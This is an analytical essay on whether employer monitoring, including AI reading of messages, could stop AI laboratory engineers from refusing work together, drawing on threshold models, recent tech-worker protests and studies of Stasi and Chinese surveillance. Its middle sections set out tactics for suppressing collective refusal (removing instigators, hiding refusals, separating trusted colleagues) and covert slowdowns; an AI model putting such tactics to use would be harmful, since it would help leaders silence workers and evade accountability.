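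OpenAI answered the next day with a note saying its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it encouraged debate about safety. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that Balesni gave a different reason for the dismissals: "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation".

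OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, and it did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken. The researchers have given more detail, but they are describing their own conduct. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can discover a real breach and still punish it more severely when the person responsible is a critic. Knowing how OpenAI has treated other employees who made similar mistakes would help show whether that happened here.

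Logs alone would not settle the dispute. They could show that Wang opened an executive's email, but the entry would look much the same whether Wang did so by accident or on purpose. A rule that flagged messages to METR would have flagged Korbak constantly, because writing to METR was his job.

All three had made their worries public. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and Wang had signed a public petition with 1,385 others asking the US government to pace AI development. An employer that knows who its critics are could use monitoring mainly to look for a rule they have broken, and with years of emails and access logs it could probably find some breach by almost anyone. Nothing published shows that OpenAI used monitoring this way.

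The evidence of a chilling effect comes mostly from former employees. One of them, Pamela Mishkin, warned staff at AI laboratories that a company could dismiss them at any moment. According to thezvi, current employees had not commented publicly on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, or thought it wrong to discuss colleagues' employment without knowing the facts.

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* relayed a report that OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. In 2023, after an outsider hacked into the company, he had sent some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". If his account is right, a company that treats security warnings as disloyalty can lose the people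 most worried about its security.

The letter asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would let staff know which conversations were allowed and make it harder for managers to decide afterwards that one was a breach.

### Practice at Google and Anthropic

Google had plenty of records about Linwei Ding, an engineer who worked on its AI supercomputers, but did not stop him in time. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm* reports that he uploaded 500 files from his work laptop to the cloud between May 2022 and May 2023, in a way that avoided immediate detection. If he spread the uploads evenly, at about ten files a week, they would never have triggered a rule that flagged anyone who copied 100 files at once.

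Google's badge records were also misleading. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology* reports that a colleague scanned Ding's badge so that he appeared to be at work when he was in China. Google officials discovered this when they reviewed surveillance footage, after Ding had resigned and they had learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing conference as head of a Chinese company. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

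In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that staff needed a second person's authorisation to access model weights, its most valuable files, and that it limited the rate at which data could leave the systems holding them. Neither measure requires reading anyone's messages, so a laboratory can make theft much harder without learning anything about its engineers' opinions.

A company that collected its engineers' private doubts in one archive would also give hackers another target. In late October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contact details and basic user account records.

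### Government vetting for laboratory staff

The US government has offered AI companies help with vetting, but it does not appear to have proposed compulsory clearances or continuous vetting for AI laboratory staff in general. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not specify who would be vetted, what records the government would check or what would happen to someone who failed.

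The memorandum also forbids national security agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech. That restriction does not cover a private laboratory watching its own staff, and nobody can enforce it in court. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the military depends. This passage does not mention employees, but a company that had signed a contract on those terms would have a new reason to worry about engineers who might stop work.

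Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes three levels of vetting, especially for foreign staff. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy model weights or disable safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, with criteria borrowed from government clearances. The proposal comes from outside experts and is not government policy.

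California law complicates the plan because an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person, get written permission and let her request a copy of the report. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive information to itself and send the laboratory only a recommendation about access. This would protect intelligence sources, but an engineer might lose access to her work because of a file that neither she nor her employer could read. A clearance holder facing revocation is normally entitled to written reasons and an appeal.

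A full clearance requirement would also be disruptive, because clearances normally go only to US citizens. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, though many may since have become citizens. Officials reportedly considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June.

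Anthropic's staff then faced a version of that ban. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its best models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, having kept some engineers from the models without vetting anyone.

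ClearanceJobs reports that the Intelligence Authorization Act calls for an "AI Security Playbook" covering insider threats, clearance decisions and the protection of model weights, and requires intelligence officials to consult AI developers about it. The site also describes continuous vetting for AI engineers, but this is a hypothetical example and not part of the provision.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 does not add staff vetting. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. All four concern how AI systems behave and whether the controls on them work.

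On 4 October President Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its leaders include the Director of National Intelligence and the director of OPM. They could address the vetting of laboratory staff in the report, but the announced plans do not mention it.

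## How engineers come to refuse together, and where monitoring could stop them

An engineer who thinks her laboratory's project is dangerous has to guess what her colleagues will do, because the leader can easily dismiss her if she stops work alone. Her colleagues face the same problem, so even if most of them object, they can keep working for months because nobody wants to be the first to stop. Monitoring could keep them working without changing anyone's mind about the project.

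### How one person can change the outcome

The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a simple model of such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins. At that point, the person stands to gain more than they lose by joining. People with a threshold of 0, whom Granovetter calls instigators, will act alone. His main example is a riot, but he also applies the model to strikes, where he expects people who are easy to fire to have higher thresholds.

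Suppose 100 engineers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must stop work before that engineer will. The engineer with threshold 0 stops first. The engineer with threshold 1 stops next, then the engineer with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have stopped.

Now suppose the engineer with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The instigator still stops work, but nobody is willing to be second, so the other 99 carry on. The two groups are almost identical, yet a manager who saw only the results would think the first was full of rebels and the second had a single troublemaker.

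Granovetter describes the process with one equation:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60 percent have stopped work, at the next step everyone with a threshold of up to 60 percent will have stopped. The process ends when F(r) = r, because nobody else is ready to join.

Real thresholds would probably cluster around an average. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, was below about 12.2, no more than about six people acted. Just above that value, nearly all 100 did. A leader who knew the average threshold of 100 engineers therefore still couldn't tell whether to expect about six refusals or nearly 100.

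Chance also affects whether a team refuses. Suppose a large company has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99 percent and picks 100 of them at random for a project. Granovetter's calculation gives a 37 percent chance that the team has no instigator, and a 14 percent chance that it has exactly one, who acts alone because nobody has a threshold of 1 percent. In more than half of such teams, everyone or nearly everyone would stay at work even without monitoring.

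### What colleagues hide from each other

In Granovetter's model, engineers can see who has already acted. Before anyone acts, they can go only by what their colleagues say, and people often hide their views when honesty could hurt them. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Kuran (1989), *Sparks and prairie fires*, sets out a full model, and Kuran (1991), *Now out of Never*, applies the idea to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe.

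In the model, a person gains something from being on good terms with one side and something from being honest. She openly opposes the government, or in this case the project, when:

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Her private view, x, runs from 0 for full support to 1 for full opposition. S is the share of people she expects to oppose the project openly. F is the social reward for siding with the opponents, and f is the social reward for siding with the leader. Each reward grows with the size of that side. N is the value she places on honesty, which is greatest when her public position matches her private one.

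Suppose an engineer is completely opposed to the project and expects a share S of her colleagues to speak out. The reward is 10 × S for speaking out and 10 × (1 − S) for staying quiet, and honesty is worth 4 points to her. She speaks out if S is above 30 percent. If monitoring adds a penalty of 4 points for speaking out, that threshold rises to 50 percent, even though her opinion of the project has not changed.

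In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population is completely opposed to the government, yet nobody speaks out because everyone expects the others to stay quiet. If people came to expect open opposition from just over 15 percent, the whole population would end up opposing the government. Most of the discontent needed for a revolution already exists, but people lack a reason to think that others will act.

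Kuran's model also assumes that people do not act in the hope of changing the result, because one person makes too little difference. That is reasonable for a citizen of a large country, but less so for one of the three engineers who understand a satellite's launch software. She may refuse alone because she knows the launch cannot go ahead without her. Kuran does allow some people's public positions to count for more than others', so a small but influential group can bring about a large change.

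Most of Kuran's historical evidence is about how badly informed people were. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that people who hide their views leave the government, the opposition and one another badly informed.

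This is a plausible account of why revolutions surprise people, but it is hard to test because almost any surprise fits it. Slee (2013), in *Notes on Identity, Institutions, and Uprisings*, objects that such theories do not account for organisations. A union or a standing group of worried engineers can count its supporters privately and arrange for them to act on the same day, so nobody has to go first.

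The most important assumption for a leader with AI is that nobody can see what would make a person join. *The Logic of Revolutions* (Kuran and Romero, 2019) gives this as a reason why revolutions are usually impossible to foresee. If software could infer engineers' private views from their messages, the leader might know how many objected before the engineers did. An engineer's threshold, the number of colleagues she would need beside her before she refused, would still be harder to learn than her opinion. She may never have written that number down, and it could change in an afternoon.

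### Removing people, frightening them and keeping them apart

Monitoring could help a leader remove the people who would act first. It could also frighten everyone else, or stop engineers from finding out what their colleagues think. The table shows how each of these three effects would change the outcome for the 100 engineers, and then for the same group after a shared grievance, such as a fatal accident, has lowered every threshold by 10. With the lower thresholds, 11 people are willing to act alone.

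| Thresholds | What the leader does | Engineers who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | Nothing | All 100 |
| 0 to 99 | Removes the engineer with threshold 0 | None of the remaining 99 |
| 0 to 99 | Removes the engineer with threshold 50 | 50 of the remaining 99 |
| 0 to 99 | Raises every threshold by 1 through fear | None |
| 0 to 99 | Hides half of the refusals from everyone else | 1 |
| 10 lower | Nothing | All 100 |
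| 10 lower | Removes ten of the 11 instigators | All of the remaining 90 |
| 10 lower | Removes all 11 instigators | None of the remaining 89 |
| 10 lower | Hides half of the refusals from everyone else | 21 |

These results follow from the condition for a full cascade given by Macy and Evtushenko (2020) in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. At every stage, the number of people whose thresholds have been met must be greater than the number already acting. In the original group the margin is exactly one at every stage, so removing anyone stops the cascade at that person's place. After the grievance the margin is about ten, so the leader has to find nearly all the early movers to make any difference.

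If the software detected each instigator with 70 percent probability, it would have a 70 percent chance of finding the only one in the original group but about a 2 percent chance of finding all 11, assuming the detections were independent.

Monitoring can prevent a joint refusal by frightening engineers, even if the leader identifies none of them. If the group's thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone ends up refusing. If fear raises the average to 28 and leaves the spread unchanged, only two or three do. But if monitoring frightens most engineers and angers a few, the spread could grow as well. With an average of 28 and a standard deviation of 15, nearly everyone refuses again.

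Hiding refusals can also work without a list of suspects. In the example with the grievance, hiding half of the refusals cuts the number who refuse from 100 to 21, a far larger drop than the leader gets by removing ten of the 11 instigators. A company could delete posts, close discussion groups or ask people who resign to keep their reasons private. This would be harder if the engineers worked in the same room and could see the empty desks.

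People also respond more to friends than to strangers. Granovetter gives the example of someone who will join once half of a crowd of 100 has acted. Only 48 have, so she would normally hold back. But 15 of her 20 friends are among them, and if she counts each friend twice, the total is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and she joins. A leader who knew which engineers trusted each other could weaken a refusal by moving a few of them to different buildings, without dismissing anyone.

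Keeping engineers apart can work against a leader, though. Engineers who talk freely sometimes discover that fewer colleagues agree with them than they had hoped, and give up on refusing. If they cannot talk, some may overestimate their support and refuse anyway. Engineers also need to talk to one another about their work, so restricting conversation will slow the project the leader is trying to protect.

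### When the cascade finds another start

The examples so far assume that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko added a little randomness, using this probability that a person acts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m × (T − L)))

T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already acting, and m sets how closely people follow their thresholds. With m at 0.2, someone with a threshold of 10 has about a 12 percent chance of acting at each step when nobody else has acted. She might act this early because she had a bad morning or misjudged how many others were about to join her.

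With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, about a quarter of groups of 100 reached nearly full participation when everyone followed their thresholds exactly. With randomness, all of them did within 25 steps, because somebody eventually acted early and bridged each gap between thresholds. Groups of 1,000 needed ten steps. Groups of ten remained unpredictable even after 100 steps, because they had wider gaps and fewer people who might bridge them.

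This suggests that removing early movers would work better for a leader in a small specialist team than in a large laboratory. In a large group, the person who starts the refusal may not have planned it, so monitoring software would have no plan to detect. But these are simulations, in which people can join and then drop out without penalty. A real engineer who walked out by mistake might lose their job. Real refusals also have deadlines, so there may be too few opportunities for one to start by chance.

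Bueno de Mesquita (2017) gives another reason to doubt that removing organisers would be enough. In his model of revolution, active leaders appear only in societies that are already prepared to take part, so the leaders may be more a sign of that readiness than its cause. An engineer might start a petition because ten people have complained to her over lunch. If the company transfers her, the other ten remain, and one of them may start another petition.

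### How monitoring can backfire

Engineers who are afraid say less, so the leader knows less about what they think. Suppose 60 of 100 engineers object to a project and 40 of them say so at work. After the company announces that it is reading messages, only five still say so. The project looks much more popular, although all 60 still object. If the leader relies on the monitoring software, he may give an order that he would have postponed had he known about the 60.

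Punishing one engineer can give the others a reason to refuse. In the original group, removing the engineer with threshold 0 leaves thresholds of 1 to 99, and nobody refuses. But if her dismissal angers the others enough to lower each threshold by just 1, the thresholds become 0 to 98, and all 99 refuse. A dismissal can have this effect if it angers people more than it frightens them, which probably depends on how popular the person was and whether colleagues believe the company's stated reason.

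The leader also has to keep enough engineers to do the work. Suppose the project needs at least 85 of the 100, and a serious grievance lowers every threshold by 20. Now 21 people are willing to act alone. Even if he identifies them perfectly, removing them leaves 79 engineers, so the project stops anyway. Moving them to other work at the laboratory would leave the same shortage.

Some engineers may refuse covertly by working slowly, leaving a fault for someone else to find or asking for one more test. One person can do this without a chat group, and the risk is low because honest engineering is often slow. Suppose a task takes honest engineers 10 weeks on average, with a standard deviation of 3 weeks. About a quarter of them would take at least 12 weeks, so an engineer who deliberately took that long would be hard to distinguish from them.

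A leader who looked at 25 such tasks together would have a better chance, because an average of 12 weeks would be very unlikely if everyone were working normally. He could infer that the team had slowed down, though not who was responsible. He would also need a reliable estimate of how long the work should take, which usually comes from the engineers. AI that could do a similar task might give him an independent estimate, but it could not easily distinguish reluctance from a shortage of parts or a confusing specification.

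### Five protests at technology companies

Technology workers have protested together several times in recent years, and employers have responded in very different ways. These cases are a biased sample, because a refusal that an employer stopped early would seldom become public. They still give some idea of how workers organise and how visible their organising is.

**Google's Project Maven, 2018.** In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. In early 2018, employees who objected spread word of the project on internal discussion boards and mailing lists. By early April more than 3,000 had signed a letter asking the chief executive to end the work, and about a dozen people later resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract.

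The campaign lasted roughly three months, and much of it took place on systems Google owned, so a simple keyword search could have found it in the first weeks. But Google hardly needed one, because employees argued openly and addressed their letter to the chief executive. They won even though less than 5 percent of the workforce signed. The signatories included people whose skills Google wanted to keep, and the publicity threatened its ability to hire more of them.

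On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff organised over the weekend through a shared document, private conversations and public posts of support for Altman. By Monday most of them had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and by late Tuesday the company had agreed to bring him back.

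This case comes closest to Granovetter's full cascade. The dismissal was a sudden grievance that everyone learned of at once, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made signing much less risky. Staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because a planned share sale was in doubt. Monitoring could have detected the letter within hours, but the board would have had little time to act on it. Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, also signed.

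Kuran's theory also applies to the last people to sign. Once nearly everyone had signed, not signing would have stood out. Some of the 700 may have cared little about Altman but signed to avoid explaining themselves to their colleagues. The letter is therefore much better evidence of what people were willing to do than of what they privately thought.

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 50 in all. The campaign behind the sit-ins had existed since 2021, with public meetings, petitions and a website, and the protesters broadcast the sit-ins, so Google could see most of this without reading private messages.

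The contract continued, and the dismissals did not set off a wider refusal. Under the model, this is the expected result if the company had removed people with low thresholds and left a gap behind them. It is also the expected result if most of their colleagues had never objected strongly to the contract. As Granovetter warned, the outcome alone cannot show which explanation is right.

In April 2025 two Microsoft employees interrupted the company's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations to protest against its work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft ended their employment. In May staff found that emails containing words such as "Palestine" and "Gaza" were not arriving. Microsoft said it was trying to reduce mass political emails. In August protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, and the company dismissed more people.

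The campaign had been running for about a year by the time of the first interruption, partly in public and partly on company email. Microsoft knew about it, removed people and restricted a channel. The protests still went on for months, but they never became a mass refusal. In September Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft credited that reporting for its decision, so the protests may have played only a limited part.

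The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on launch day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). More than nine in ten of the 1,224 had signed by the end of the first day.

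Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but it is unclear how long this took. The signatories worked for rival companies, so no single employer's network would have held the whole conversation. Monitoring at one company could have identified its own staff who took part, but would have revealed little about the size of the effort.

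No company had much reason to stop the letter, though. The Decoder names Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories, and *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both companies welcomed it. The letter was a request to the government and carried no threat to stop work. thezvi points out that its wording made it easy to sign, because people could support preparing for a slowdown without saying it was time for one.

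The signatories did not all agree with one another either. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. An employer who took his signature as evidence that he would refuse an order would probably be wrong.

The letter could still make a later refusal easier. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that he had signed because it helped establish "common knowledge". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. An engineer who thought she was alone can now look up colleagues who share at least some of her worries. Her employer can read the same list and get the names of hundreds of possible critics for free.

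In all five cases, the outcome seems not to have depended on whether the employer could detect the organising. Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025 had plenty of warning, and OpenAI's board had almost none that it could use. Secret monitoring might matter more where engineers are too frightened to organise openly, as they might be in a government laboratory or under a leader prepared to punish them harshly. The first private conversations would then be the only sign of organising, but they would also be the most likely to move off the employer's systems.

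### Who watches the watchers

A leader who distrusts his engineers still depends on the people who monitor them. Those people may share the engineers' doubts, especially if they used to work with them. A sympathetic analyst can help the engineers without leaking anything, by closing an alert about a petition as a false alarm, and the leader may never learn of the alert.

The leader could hire more people to watch the analysts, but somebody would have to watch them too. The example laboratory with 5,000 engineers would need 625 human readers, one for every eight engineers. At the same ratio, 78 people would watch the readers, ten would watch the 78, and one would watch the ten. That makes 714 people, and the leader would still have to trust the last one because nobody would be watching that person.

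AI makes this chain much shorter. If a language model read the messages, six people could review the ones it flagged, and the leader could supervise all six himself. He could also test whether they reported invented messages, but he would need someone he trusted to plant them.

Besides reviewers, the leader needs people to install the software on every computer, keep the servers running, update the model and write its instructions. If that takes another six people, the leader depends on 12. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of exposing the programme in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of exposure is then about 22 percent in one year and 70 percent over five, whereas with 625 readers exposure would be practically certain within a year.

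These 12 people would also be the only ones in the laboratory who knew how many of the engineers objected. If one of them revealed that 60 percent did, the engineers would learn from the leader's own system that they were in the majority. In Kuran's model, such news can start a cascade. Communist Czechoslovakia's government took this risk seriously. *Now out of Never* quotes a warning in the government's official bulletin on public opinion that the contents were "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

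The leader could set the software to send its results only to him, so that no analyst saw the total. He would then have to read the flags himself, with nobody else to check them for mistakes. The engineers who maintained the system could probably still see the results, because people who can repair a database can usually read it.

An AI company would have particular difficulty monitoring its engineers because they are the people who understand its models best. They might notice a new program reading their messages, or be asked to build it. The company could buy the system from a supplier, but it would depend on the supplier's engineers, who might also object. A supplier can also forbid this use or cut off the service.

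More capable AI could take over some of this maintenance and bring the number below 12. It would have to install and repair software, find its own faults and resist tampering by skilled engineers. A leader with such an AI might also be able to use it for much of the engineers' own work. He would then be close to the situation Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about in *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which a leader no longer needs the engineers and their refusal would do him little harm. Until then, he needs at least a few people to maintain the monitoring, and they can switch it off.

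## What the evidence says about surveillance and collective action

East Germany used human watchers to try to prevent collective action. In the 1980s its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together about 1.3 percent of the population, according to *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019). At the same ratio, the example laboratory with 5,000 engineers would have 25 full-time security staff and 42 informers.

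### Informers in East Germany

The informers were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs, reported on friends and colleagues, and regularly met a Stasi officer in secret. The Stasi chose them and generally turned volunteers away. It also had offices inside seven strategically important companies and universities. These institutions are the closest East German counterpart to a monitored laboratory.

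The Stasi preferred quiet penalties to trials. A student it suspected might not get into university, and a worker might miss a promotion or lose their job. Officers also spread half-true stories to ruin people's reputations. Historians cited by Lichter and colleagues believe that merely knowing the Stasi was there kept people from talking freely except in very small groups.

Lichter and colleagues studied how Stasi informers affected people after the regime had gone. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented, so the researchers could not simply compare counties with many and few informers. Instead, they compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. These counties had the same laws but could have very different numbers of informers, because the Stasi's district offices largely decided for themselves how to watch their territory,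 while the central government controlled almost everything else. The researchers used the informer density in the rest of each district to predict the density in each county. They then followed people who had lived in these counties through a household survey that reached East Germany in June 1990.

The share of residents who actively spied ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 percent. An increase of one standard deviation, or a little over a third of the average, had these effects:

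- Trust in strangers fell by 0.1 standard deviations.
- Monthly income fell by €84.
- The share of time people spent unemployed rose by 1.4 percentage points.

People from heavily watched counties were also less interested in politics and less likely to work for themselves. Trust fell before the economic losses appeared, and lower levels of education explained much of those losses.

The design is strong, but the study measured trust in 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had closed. It shows that surveillance did lasting damage to trust, but not how much dissent the informers prevented at the time. The change in trust would also be hard to notice in any one person.

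An earlier version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), found fewer patents per person and larger population losses in counties where informers had been more common. Patents are this research's closest measure of engineers' output. However, a county can also lose patents because its inventors move away, which would hurt the county more than the inventors.

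Surveillance might harm a laboratory sooner than a county, because engineers depend on colleagues to admit mistakes and point out faults. But the East German results come from a system in which a colleague could be the informer. If software read the messages instead, engineers might distrust their managers and still trust one another, which would do less harm to their work and leave them better able to organise.

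### Leaving and the collapse of 1989

Surveillance did not stop East Germans from leaving. About 2.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961, even though the Stasi had expanded greatly after the 1953 uprising. The government ended the exodus by building the Berlin Wall and ordering soldiers to shoot people trying to cross the border. From 1962 to 1988, only about 0.1 percent of the population emigrated each year.

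East Germany's decades of relative quiet after 1961 are weak evidence that surveillance would keep a team of engineers together, because the Berlin Wall also kept people from leaving. An employer can make leaving expensive, for example by delaying a payout of shares, but it cannot stop the satellite engineer from giving notice, and a scarce specialist may have another offer within a week.

The East German regime fell in 1989 with its informer network intact. In a report that June, the Stasi counted about 2,500 active opponents in some 160 groups. On 9 October, around 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces did not stop them. The Stasi knew a great deal about the organisers, but most of the marchers had not belonged to any opposition group. This fits the threshold model, in which a leader can identify the people willing to act first and still misjudge how many would follow.

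Surveillance may still have delayed the collapse by decades. The government had lasted 40 years, and it fell after the Soviet Union had made clear that it would not send troops to save it. A leader who needed his engineers for only six months might accept a method that eventually failed.

### More protest and less sabotage in Poland

*Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2022) uses formerly classified records to compare communities in communist Poland. Communities exposed to secret police officers were more likely to organise protests but engaged in less sabotage. Because police tend to go where they expect trouble, the study also used the placement of Catholic priests who spied for the regime to isolate the effect of surveillance.

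Interviews and archives suggested that protest increased because surveillance made many people angry and gave them a reason to show where their loyalties lay. Protesters avoided sabotage so that bystanders and officials would see that their aims were political.

If engineers reacted in the same way, monitoring would work as a security measure but would not prevent refusal. It might discourage an engineer from damaging a system or leaving a fault in place, but make her more willing to sign a petition. However, Poland's protesters had advantages that most engineers lack, including a powerful Church and, from 1980, an independent trade union with millions of members. Anger is less likely to lead to a strike when there is no organisation to call one. Monitoring would also not anger engineers until they learned of it.

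### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of nearly three million government contracts with news data on local protests, public demands and threats. It found that police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area.

Police in the places with the most unrest buy the most AI, so it is hard to tell whether the technology works. Beraja and colleagues therefore used combinations of weather and other conditions that help to predict local unrest, such as thunder on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China. They tested whether these conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

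When the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. When they had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect was about half as large. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce it either, which makes it less likely that the result is explained by better government in places with more AI.

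The published standard error implies a 95 percent range around the estimate of a quarter, from almost nothing to about half. The study counted only unrest that reached the news, so it cannot show whether people became more content or just stayed at home. Beraja and colleagues say they do not believe AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This offers some real-world support for the earlier cost estimate, in which software replaced most of the watchers but people still had to review what it found.

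Police use facial recognition to identify strangers in a crowd. It would add little in a laboratory, where the employer already knows who everyone is but not what they think. Surveillance that keeps protesters at home also ends their protest, but engineers can still resist at their desks by working slowly.

In the study's one measure of output at AI companies, firms that won their first security contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have. Any objections from their engineers did not prevent this increase, but the study did not measure engineers' opinions, so there may have been few objections.

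### Arresting a few or satisfying everyone

Surveillance can also change what a government offers people who are not protesting. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator who cannot tell radical opponents from moderate ones has to spend money on everyone, for example through welfare. This satisfies enough moderates to leave the radicals without followers. If surveillance reveals who the radicals are, arresting them becomes cheaper.

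Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, which linked police databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If someone on a watch list of petitioners booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop them from getting there. Counties with a complete system by 2005 later spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on public security than comparable counties without one. The range reflects two methods with different assumptions.

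A later phase put networks of street cameras in about 660 pilot counties. The cameras added about 0.1 political prisoners a year to a county average of 0.13, nearly doubling it. Spending on welfare and agriculture also grew more slowly in counties with the earlier system.

The difference in political prisoners had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation. Engineers would probably learn to hide faster than most people. The results show what the government did with its information, but not how many protests it prevented.

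Xu's reasoning applies to a laboratory better than the arrests do. Suppose the leader could satisfy all 5,000 engineers with a bonus of $10,000 each, for a total of $50 million. If he knew which 20 people would start a refusal, he could replace them for $6 million, at the earlier assumed cost of $300,000 each. But the moderately accurate software in the earlier example flagged 512 people to find 14 of the 20. Replacing all 512 would cost about $154 million and leave six organisers in place. Paying the bonus would be cheaper unless he could reduce the list to fewer than 167 names.

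Money might not persuade engineers who think the project is wrong. The equivalent of welfare spending would then be a concession about the work itself, like Google's 2018 decision not to renew its drone contract. More accurate monitoring could make a leader less willing to offer such concessions, even if he never dismissed anyone.

### When technology helps both sides

Technology that helps a leader find organisers can also help those organisers find supporters. Dragu and Lupu (2020) built a mathematical model of this contest in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*. It covers preventive repression, which aims to stop opponents before they can organise, rather than reactive repression, which punishes them after they act.

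In the model, the government chooses how much effort to put into prevention, and an opposition group chooses how much to put into organising. The government gains more from prevention when the opposition works harder, but the opposition gains less from organising when the government does more to prevent it. Technology that makes both activities easier therefore leads to more prevention and makes prevention more likely to succeed.

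A simple numerical version shows how this happens. Let r be the chance that monitoring stops the organisers, and p the chance that a refusal succeeds if monitoring does not stop it. Success is worth 1 to the engineers and costs the leader 1. Organising costs the engineers c × p² / 2, and monitoring costs the leader k × r² / 2. If each side makes the best choice given what the other does, the results are:

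r = 1 / (1 + c × k)

p = k / (1 + c × k)

The overall chance of a successful refusal is (1 − r) × p. If c and k both start at 2, technology can change the outcome in these ways:

| What technology makes cheaper | Chance that monitoring stops the organisers | Chance of a successful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 32% |
| Organising, at half the cost | 33% | 44% |
| Monitoring, at half the cost | 33% | 22% |
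| Both, at half the cost | 50% | 25% |

Technology that helps only the organisers leaves the leader worse off, and Dragu and Lupu conclude that authoritarian governments would block it whenever they could. An employer can control the chat programs on its own computers, but it has much less control over its engineers' personal phones.

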